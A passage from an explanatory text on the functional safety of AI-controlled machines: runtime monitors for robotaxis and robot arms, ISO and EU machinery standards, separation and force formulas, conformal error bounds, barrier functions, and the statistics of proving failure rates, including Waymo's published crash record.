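The order of these checks matters. The AI's own constraint check depends partly on its predictions, so a wrong prediction can let a bad action through. The local check avoids this weakness if its limits apply to the command itself. Packt counted eight safety mechanisms in all, which also include dropping actions about which the model is uncertain, falling back on ordinary control rules, and letting operators take over at any time. It put the average energy saving at around 30%.

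A large saving was evidently possible within the constraints, but cooling is an easy case for this design. Buildings warm up slowly enough for a five-minute cycle, the older control rules provide a tested backup, and a mistake would most likely damage servers rather than hurt people.

### Where no simple monitor can judge the scene

Nobody can define a safety limit for a street the way chemists can define the temperature at which a reactor becomes dangerous. A radar monitor can detect a solid object in the taxi's path, but it cannot recognize that flashing lights on a school bus mean the taxi must wait.

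Suppose that the taxi's software makes 100 dangerous errors in a million hours. In 80, the taxi heads for a solid object, and in the other 20, the software misinterprets the scene while the road ahead looks clear. A radar monitor that fails 1 time in 1,000 would catch all but about 20 of these errors. Making the monitor ten times as reliable would barely reduce that number, because nearly all the remaining errors are of a kind it cannot detect.

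Builders can instead check for camera images that the AI's training did not prepare it to handle. Simple range checks do this poorly, because a foggy image can have normal values in every pixel and still be unlike anything in the training data. The network's own confidence is not a safe guide either, since TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

A monitor that judges the whole scene would probably need its own learned component. If two networks each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss one in a million. If the second network also misses a tenth of the pedestrians the first one misses, both will miss one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Using different training data, labelling rules, sensors and development teams should reduce this overlap, but some pedestrians, such as a child in a dark coat at dusk, are hard to detect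 with any camera.

False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it stops a taxi needlessly once every 1,000 miles, the fleet of 1,000 taxis makes 70,000 needless emergency stops a year, as many as it makes for good reason, and each could cause a rear-end collision. The taxi also can't simply switch off, because it may have to cross a lane of traffic to reach a safe place. The backup controller therefore needs to perceive the road nearly as well as the AI it replaces. The robot arm is easier to safeguard, because standing still is usually safe and a scanner can treat anything that comes close as a person.

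### The standards for cars and for AI

ISO 26262 grades hazardous events on its own scale, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with ordinary quality management below A. Many of a driverless taxi's functions are graded closer to D because there is no driver to step in. For random hardware faults, the usual target at ASIL D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The two scales do not convert exactly because an ASIL already accounts for exposure and the driver's ability to intervene.

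The standard also lets a carmaker split a requirement between two parts, provided they are independent. A requirement at ASIL D can become two at ASIL B, or it can stay at D for a monitor while the part it monitors needs only quality management. With the second split, a carmaker could use a learned planner without proving it to ASIL D, but the monitor would have to judge traffic and meet ASIL D on its own.

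| Document | Subject | Grading | Treatment of learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions in any industry | SIL 1 to 4 | Assumes conventional software |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of car electronics | ASIL A to D | Assumes conventional software |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of a car system that works as built | None; the maker sets an acceptance criterion | Annex on machine learning |
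| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | None of its own | Rules on data, training, evaluation and the safety argument |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in and around safety functions | Usage levels and technology classes | Guidance without binding requirements |

ISO 21448 suits misjudgements better than ISO 26262 does, because its users search for conditions, such as low sun, that trigger a wrong response and then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects the two car standards to the development of learned components. For example, a developer has to specify what the training data must cover and argue that the tests were sufficient. But the document gives no failure rate that would qualify a trained network as an ASIL D part, so the carmaker still has to derive one from the target for the whole vehicle.

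ISO and IEC are now turning TR 5469 into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to its entry on the Serbian standards institute (ISS) site, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

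### Self-evolving safety components in EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transition period in which manufacturers may choose between the two. The regulation's list of high-risk products, as published by the Council of the European Union, includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines that have such systems built in. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but they must involve an outside body for the six categories on that list (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Their risk assessment must also cover foreseen software updates and any intended change in the machine's behaviour over its life. Safety software that makes decisions must store data on each one, according to the trade association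 CEMA.

The certification company Intertek (2025) takes "self-evolving" to include behaviour that a system learned in training and no longer changes. The term seems to describe a system that keeps learning at work, which would exempt most networks now in use. On Intertek's broader reading, a camera network that stops the robot arm when a person approaches needs an outside assessment. A network that only plans the arm's path, while a conventional scanner stops the arm, would not fall into these categories because it does not perform the safety function. The law is thus one more reason for builders to choose a monitor and override.

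The more detailed duties for AI will come later. A European Union law that took effect on 27 July 2026 removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that manufacturers may rely on standards for the AI Act until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the general health and safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

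In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Social Europe), Ståhl and Romani object that workers will have no AI-specific legal protection until then. Their example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and never triggers the emergency brake. They are right that the Machinery Regulation has no counterpart yet to the AI Act's rules on data governance, although the outside assessment would cover that brake from January 2027. The same law also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until that date even without the move.

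## Setting margins of distance, speed and force

A machine that has to stop for a person keeps moving while it detects them, reacts and brakes, and the person may keep moving too. The smallest safe margin is the distance the two cover in that time, plus an allowance for measurement error. The formulas for cars and robot arms follow this pattern and differ mainly in what they assume about the brakes and the other party.

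### When another car cuts in

The European Commission expresses the margin for cut-ins as a *time to collision*, the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes speed. The automated car must avoid the crash if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is at least

*T* = *v* / 2*b* + *t* + *s* / 2

Here *v* is the speed at which the car is approaching the other vehicle, *b* is the car's maximum deceleration, *t* is the time it takes to start emergency braking, and *s* is the time the brakes then take to reach full force. The first term is divided by 2 because a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. The last term is halved because the brakes apply about half their full force on average while the force builds up.

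For most vehicles the Commission assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a build-up time of 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the formula gives 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, or a gap of 27 metres. For a shuttle with standing or unbelted passengers, the assumed deceleration is only 2.4 m/s², because hard braking could throw them to the floor. The required time rises to 3.63 seconds and the gap to 61 metres. If a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, however, the Commission assumes 6 m/s² even with standing passengers, accepting the risk that passengers fall in order to protect the pedestrian or cyclist.

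The rule applies once the other vehicle is more than 30 cm into the lane, provided it was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. It applies in all weather. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 2.33 seconds at 60 km/h, so braking alone would not be enough for a cut-in at two seconds. The car would have to steer clear or stay off such roads. A manufacturer may use other parameters if it documents them and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

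Margins are larger when a human has to do the braking. When an automated car turns across traffic that has priority, the Commission assumes that the approaching driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². If that driver is travelling at 50 km/h, the time to collision must never fall below 3.8 seconds. When a vehicle cuts in front of an automated car that is closing on it at 50 km/h, the automated car needs a time to collision of 1.41 seconds.

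### Following another car

The Commission also requires an automated car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can. The best-known formula for the necessary gap belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. The minimum gap is

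*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

where *v* is the speed of the following car and *u* the speed of the car ahead. The following car takes a time *t* to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at *a* during that time. It then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car ahead brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms are the distance that the following car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

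Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the following car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the gap must be 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the following car can brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls from 57.8 to 38.5 metres, and the required gap falls to about 24 metres.

| Braking of the following car | Car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² | Car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² | Car ahead stops instantly |
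|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 43 m | 48 m | 68 m |
| 6 m/s² | 24 m | 29 m | 49 m |

The minimum gap ranges from 24 to 68 metres at the same speed, depending only on assumptions about brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, as long as the assumptions hold, a car that keeps this gap and brakes as specified whenever the gap becomes too short never hits the car ahead. They want regulators to set the parameters, because the following car cannot determine how well the car ahead brakes.

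Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined those assumptions in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* and found a missing case. The formula compares where the two cars stop, but a following car with better brakes can hit the car ahead while both are still moving. If the following car in the example brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at only 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, even though the following car gets 2.4 metres closer before its speed drops below that of the car ahead. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case.

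The larger difficulty is that braking distance depends on the road. A car on a dry, level road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can stop from 20 m/s in about 25 metres. On packed snow with a coefficient of 0.3 and a 5% downhill slope, it needs 82 metres. Cornering uses some of the grip available for braking, and hot brakes or worn tyres weaken braking further. Koopman and colleagues point out that a single worst-case gap for all roads would be so long that few people would want the car.

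One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into small segments, such as "dry and level" or "icy hill", and define the worst case separately for each. The car is then provably safe within a segment if it has identified the segment correctly. But if a learned component classifies the road surface and mistakes ice for wet asphalt, the car keeps a gap that is much too short and gets no warning of the error.

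### Distance from a robot arm

For a robot arm, the *protective separation distance* is the distance from a person at which the arm must start to stop. The formula dates from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 of 2016. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, made it binding. It has six terms:

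*Sp* = *Sh* + *Sr* + *Ss* + *C* + *Zd* + *Zr*

The table shows them for an arm moving towards a person at 1 m/s. The other values are settings from the experiments in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026): a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² (which stops the arm in 0.4 seconds), a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and a fixed allowance of 25 cm.

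| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *Sh* | Distance the person walks while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) = 0.88 m |
| *Sr* | Distance the arm moves before it brakes | 1 × 0.15 = 0.15 m |
| *Ss* | Distance the arm moves while braking | 1² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.20 m |
| *C* | How far a hand can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.25 m, including *Zd* and *Zr* |
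| *Zd* | Error in the measured position of the person | included in *C* |
| *Zr* | Error in the measured position of the arm | included in *C* |
| *Sp* | Protective separation distance | 1.48 m |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total. It also increases the extra distance needed when the arm moves faster, because the person keeps walking while the arm stops. At 2 m/s the arm takes twice as long to stop, and the distance rises to 2.87 metres. Engineers can also reverse the formula to find the highest speed allowed at a given distance. With a person one metre away, this arm may move at up to 0.56 m/s, and at half a metre the limit is close to zero.

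The walking speed is an assumption too. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), a system that does not measure a person's speed assumes 1.6 m/s, or 2 m/s when the person is within half a metre. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.65 metres in the time the arm needs to stop, and would reach it before it stopped.

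### Limits on contact force

Where people and robot arms share a workbench, a gap of 1.48 metres is often impossible, so the alternative is to allow contact but limit its force. ISO/TS 15066 lists limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body, based on when contact starts to hurt. For both the hand and the chest, the limit is 140 newtons (the weight of about 14 kg) if the robot traps the body part, and twice that for a brief impact from which the body part can recoil. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218:2025 kept these values. The values are formally only guidance, but the binding text refers to them and requires the company that installs the robot to measure the forces and pressures of contact.

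*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The method treats the body part as a spring, and requires that the energy of the impact not compress the spring beyond the permitted force. This gives

*v* = *F* × √((1/*m* + 1/*M*) / *k*)

where *v* is the highest permitted speed of the arm towards the person, *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *m* and *M* are the effective masses of the arm and the body part. The effective mass is the part of the total mass that takes part in the impact.

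ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kg, so a robot arm with an effective mass of 15 kg may hit it at up to 0.54 m/s. A hand is stiffer, at 75 newtons per millimetre, but its effective mass is only 0.6 kg and it moves out of the way easily, so the limit is 1.35 m/s. If the hand is flat on a table, it cannot recoil and in effect has the mass of the table. A lower force limit also applies, and the permitted speed falls to 0.13 m/s. This speed assumes that the motors stop pushing at once.

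A sharp tool can exceed the pressure limit long before the force limit. When Bricher and Müller measured collisions with a real robot arm, force determined the safe speed for horizontal movements towards a person, but pressure also mattered for downward movements that could squeeze a body part. The permitted speed can therefore depend on where a learned component sends the arm, even if the arm and tool stay the same.

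### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting power is a reasonable last resort for a robot arm, which does little harm once it has stopped, but a two-legged robot falls over without power. ISO 10218:2025 is of limited help to makers of two-legged robots because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, the part on robot design excludes applications with mobile platforms.

A walking robot that weighs 70 kg, stands 1.7 metres tall and has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 600 joules as it falls, whereas the limit for a brief impact on the chest corresponds to 1.6 joules. If the robot topples like a rigid pole, its head reaches the floor at 7 m/s.

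In an emergency stop, such a robot has to make a controlled movement, like a crouch, and it needs power, working sensors and balance software until the movement is complete. The power supply, sensors and software therefore become part of the safety function and need their own integrity level, which is difficult if the balance software is a learned component.

The separation distance grows as well. If the robot walks at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.15 seconds and needs 1.5 seconds to crouch, a person walking towards it covers 2.64 metres in that time and the robot covers 0.9. Adding 1.7 metres in case the robot falls anyway, and the same 25 cm allowance, gives about 5.5 metres, nearly four times the distance for the arm. Few factories have that much free space around every machine, so a wheeled base that stays upright without power is often the easier choice.

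### Error bounds for learned perception

The formulas assume that positions and speeds are known, but a learned component only estimates them. Its typical error belongs in *Zd*, and its computing time adds to the reaction time. Each tenth of a second of computing lets a person walk another 16 cm.

Bricher and Müller measured both for four kinds of neural network that find people in images from a depth camera. They compared the networks' output with measurements from a motion-capture system that tracked markers on a person's body. For networks that recognise individual body parts, the depth error was about 15 cm or less when the person was within four metres of the camera, but exceeded 50 cm for some body parts at six metres. If 15 cm of the arm's 25 cm allowance is for this error, increasing that portion to 50 cm would raise the separation distance from 1.48 to 1.83 metres.

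Their upper bound for the error is the average error plus one standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, about 16% exceed this bound, or about three of the robot arm's 20 approaches an hour. That is acceptable in a feasibility study, which is how they describe their work, but not in a safety function. In some poses the networks did not detect the person at all, and no value of *Zd* can compensate for a missed detection.

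*Conformal prediction* is a more careful way to set the bound, and does not assume that the errors follow a bell curve. The developer runs, say, 999 approaches and records the largest amount by which the system overestimated the distance to the person in each one. The developer should use this largest error, not the error in each camera image, because one large error can be enough to cause a collision. The tenth largest of the 999 recorded errors, perhaps 18 cm, becomes *Zd*. If the next approach comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, the probability that its largest error exceeds 18 cm is at most 1%.

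A bound of 1% still allows the arm to exceed its margin about once every five hours. Not every such error leads to contact, since people seldom walk straight at the arm at full speed, but 1% is far above the rates that safety standards allow. Reaching those rates takes far more data. For a bound that fails once in 20 million approaches, the developer needs about 20 million recorded approaches, which would take one arm more than a century to collect.

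The 1% is also an average over all approaches. If 5% of approaches involve people in dark clothing and all the large errors occur in that group, the bound fails in one in five of those approaches.

The guarantee weakens further when conditions change. Suppose the developer recorded the errors in a clean hall, and a new process later surrounds the arm with steam in 5% of approaches. None of the errors were recorded in steam, so in the worst case the bound fails on all of those approaches, and the overall failure rate rises from 1% to about 6%. A change of season, a new camera or a different person can have the same effect. Bricher and Müller took about 1,000 samples per measurement, but all from the same subject, so a conformal bound based on them might not hold for anyone else.

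### Barrier functions for moving people

A barrier function, as in the reactor example, lets a machine approach a limit only slowly when it is close to it. In general, engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive while the machine is safe, and the controller permits only commands for which

rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ × *h*

The constant γ sets how quickly the machine may use up its remaining margin. Parma and colleagues define *h* as the smallest distance there would be between the arm and the person if the arm braked now, minus the 25 cm allowance. In one of their controllers γ is 9.65 per second, so the margin may shrink at up to 0.97 m/s when *h* is 10 cm, and at up to 0.10 m/s when *h* is 1 cm. The controller repeats the calculation 500 times a second and chooses a command that satisfies the condition and is close to the planned movement. A developer can combine the two methods by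 subtracting a conformal error bound from the measured distance before calculating *h*.

Parma and colleagues conclude that their approach mathematically guarantees safety, but their test on a real arm shows how much the guarantee depends on the inputs. When the person moved towards the arm faster than the system had estimated, *h* became negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. The arm braked and then backed away, but its motors could not reverse it instantly. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger allowance for such cases. The calculation also missed its deadline in 0.0004% of cycles, about once every eight minutes, and the controller then repeated its previous command. These missed deadlines matter less, because a person walks only about 3 mm in one cycle.

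Adding a barrier function can also change the conditions under which the developer measured the errors. If an arm that used to stop abruptly now slows smoothly and moves aside, people may stand closer to it or reach past it more often. The recorded approaches then no longer represent how people behave, even though the camera and room are the same.

### What large margins cost

Parma and colleagues also measured how much caution slows production. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, an arm with standard separation monitoring completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, or about one every six minutes. With their two barrier-function controllers, it completed 789 and 994. The faster controller gained speed partly by swerving, which made the arm miss 37% of the points on its path and move into the worker's space. The other missed 7%. The simulated person followed a recording and did not react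 to the arm, so the exact ratio means little for a real factory.

Bricher and Müller found a smaller gain with a real arm that tightened screws on an engine block. Slowing the arm according to the nearest body part made the work about 15% faster than with a laser scanner, although they tested only one person and one task. Simple rules also cause some of the slowdown. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the arm's speed rises linearly from zero at the edge of an inner zone to full speed at the edge of an outer one. If the zones around an arm with a top speed of 2 m/s end at 1.5 and 3 metres, the arm moves at 1 m/s when a person is 2.25 metres away, although the separation formula would allow 1.6 m/s.

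Longer gaps between cars reduce the number of cars a road can carry. At 20 m/s, with cars 4.5 metres long, a lane carries about 2,500 cars an hour at the 24-metre gap in the RSS example, 1,500 at 43 metres, and 1,000 if every car leaves enough room for the one ahead to stop instantly. Other drivers also move into long gaps, and the automated car then has to slow down again to restore its margin. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car that changes lanes only when the gap is so large that nobody else has to adjust their speed would block traffic in most countries.

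Needless braking can also cause crashes. Suppose a human driver follows a taxi at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². If the taxi brakes at 8 m/s² for a plastic bag, the driver would need a gap of 38 metres to avoid a collision, and so hits the taxi. If the taxi brakes at 4 m/s², a gap of 14 metres is enough. When a taxi cannot yet classify an object with confidence, it can reduce the risk of being hit from behind by braking early and gently, as long as it still has enough distance to stop by braking hard if the object turns out to be a child.

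Better information can allow a smaller margin without adding risk, but only if it is correct. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, propose using a thermal camera to distinguish people from driverless factory carts, and leaving out the walking term *Sh* for carts. In their worked example, this would cut the distance from 1.48 to 0.60 metres. With a narrow-angle camera, a person raised the highest temperature in the image by more than 5 °C at every distance up to four metres. With a wide-angle camera, a person 2.5 metres away or further produced about the same readings as an empty room. An arm that relied on the wide-angle camera could classify that person as a cart and start to brake 88 cm too late.

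## How much real operation is needed to prove a failure rate

The most direct evidence that a machine meets its target is a long period of operation without a failure. Suppose a taxi has on average λ failures per mile, and the failures are independent of one another. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a failure is

e^(−λ*n*)

which falls to 5% when λ*n* reaches 3 (more exactly, 2.996). If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a failure, any rate above 3/*n* would have given it less than a 5% chance of doing so. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate, and the shortcut itself the *rule of three*. After 3,000 failure-free hours, for example, the bound is one failure in 1,000 hours.

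The rule works for any unit of exposure, as long as the machine and its conditions stay the same. The table applies it to targets from the earlier sections.

| Claim | Failure-free exposure needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor's shutdown function fails at most once in 200 demands | 600 demands | 3,000 years at one demand in five years |
| The robot arm misses at most one person in 20 million | 60 million approaches | 340 years for one arm working day and night |
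| The taxis cause at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | 30 million hours | 9 years for 1,000 taxis |
| The taxis cause at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour | 3 billion hours | 860 years for 1,000 taxis |

Testing the first row is more feasible than it looks, because technicians can trigger the shutdown function on purpose. They can run six hundred trials, although the trials count only if they resemble real emergencies. The rate of fatal crashes can't be measured this way because testers can't deliberately cause them.

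### The miles needed for road deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

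Even a good car could easily fail this test. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver has a 95% chance of causing at least one death in 275 million miles. The chance is 78% for a car twice as safe and about 25% for one ten times as safe.

The test can continue after a death, but it then requires more miles. The 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 after one death, 6.3 after two and 17 after ten. To show that the car is no worse than the 2013 average, the fleet must then drive a total of 435 million, 578 million or 1.6 billion miles, respectively.

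Proving a modest improvement over human drivers takes far longer. If *H* is the human rate and λ the car's true rate, the required distance is roughly

*n* = λ × (2.49 / (*H* − λ))²

The constant 2.49 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of passing a car that is only as safe as a human driver. The formula gives 11 billion miles for a car 20% safer than average and 215 billion for one 5% safer, because it divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. Large improvements take far fewer miles to prove. With 578 million miles of driving, there would be about an 87% chance of showing that a car 80% safer than average beats the average.

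Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through test driving before release. They also treated the human fatality rate as exactly known, which is optimistic because it had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in under twenty years.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

Aerospace engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Software that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for one failure, which is too few to estimate a rate.

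Testing can still take impractically long when engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a real program, whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after programmers had removed 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

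They found one exception. If a system receives inputs slowly but each test takes a fraction of a second, engineers can test centuries of operation in a short time. A system that receives one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. A chemical controller is closer to this case than a car is, but a real reactor warms up no faster during a test, so the reactor would have to be simulated.

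*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. For an observer with no prior knowledge, software that has run for *t* hours without failing has a probability of *t* / (*t* + *s*) of running for another *s* hours without failing. A failure-free record therefore supports predictions about as far ahead as the record goes back. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of another 9,000.

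They also doubted that repairs help as much as people assume. Common faults show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and engineers can rule that out only by running the software for another long period.

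Both papers deal with conventional software, but their arithmetic does not depend on how the software was written. It therefore applies equally to learned components, for which engineers have even less evidence from other sources.

### Starting from other evidence

A developer usually knows something about a car before it drives on public roads. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the different possible failure rates, which the test results then update. But when failures are rare, a convenient choice of prior can determine the result. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) therefore require only a partial prior belief and assume the worst about everything it leaves open.

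Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than the average driver, and has no view about the remaining 10%. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is all on the car being barely more dangerous than the average driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Out of 1,000 such designs, 900 would be very safe and 100 would be about as dangerous as human drivers. If each drove 69 million miles, about 893 of the safe designs and 47 of the dangerous ones would still have no deaths. The dangerous designs would make up 5% of this group, so after 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million, the assessor can be 95% confident that the car is no more dangerous than the average driver.

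With only 10% initial confidence, the same method requires 476 million miles. It also requires many more miles after a death, because very safe designs hardly ever have one. To show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, a fleet with one death would need 1.2 billion miles by the ordinary calculation and 3.9 billion by the conservative one, even with the strong prior.

The saving thus depends on where the initial 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety system with no learned components, which engineers can verify by conventional means. This is plausible for a robot arm with a laser scanner but much less so for a taxi, because no simple monitor can assess a street scene.

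Another way to reduce the burden is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that for a new airliner, regulators initially need confidence only in a small fleet's first six months of operation, and that this record then supports confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet. Robotaxi companies have expanded in much the same way, but they change their software far more often than aircraft makers do.

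### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest record of driverless operation with published crash rates. The main peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Its Waymo crash data came from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark came from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the same places.

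Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag crashes and serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values consistent with the data) from 87% to 99%. Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

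By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, according to the comparison Waymo publishes on its website. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
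| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

All three outcomes have enough events for a firm conclusion, even the last, because human drivers would have had far more. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93. Front-to-rear collisions, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, showed the smallest improvement, with 88 against an expected 169. Some combinations of crash type and severity still have too few events for a firm conclusion. For example, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

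Deaths are also too rare to prove a failure rate yet. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles of human driving would lead to about three deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a significant result. Anywhere from none to all three of the crashes in the last row could have been fatal. If none were, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human average, and if one was, it would be 1.7. The count may also rise, because Waymo leaves out cases until it obtains a police report.

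The serious-injury figures make a lower death rate likely, because many crashes that seriously injure people could have killed someone. They are weaker evidence about a rare failure that kills people without first causing many lesser injuries.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics object that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate is unknown. Data on newer cars do exist, from a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in that comparison, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent models with modern driver assistance.

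Professional drivers are another natural comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had only about a million driverless miles at the time. Human drivers would have about seven injury crashes in that distance at Waymo's current benchmark crash rate for the city.

The choice of benchmark matters less here than it would for a small improvement. If careful drivers in new cars had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole difference.

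Waymo has to report even minor contacts, while about 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this, using a national estimate that may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons use no correction and show reductions at least as large, so under-reporting cannot explain the result.

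The limits on where the cars drive are more serious. Analysts cautioned that they travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The comparison excludes freeways from both Waymo's data and the benchmark, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but cannot adjust it for the time of day because the mileage data are yearly averages. The comparison is therefore reasonably fair for the streets it covers, but it does not support claims about freeways, where Waymo's construction-zone failures occurred.

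Finally, Waymo produced most of this research itself and supplies the mileage. Outsiders can check much of it, since the company publishes its data and NHTSA can investigate missing crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for all companies that report to NHTSA. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, with smaller shares of intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But the mix of crash types cannot show how often a car crashes, so estimates of the size of the reduction still depend on Waymo's mileage.

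### When the software changes

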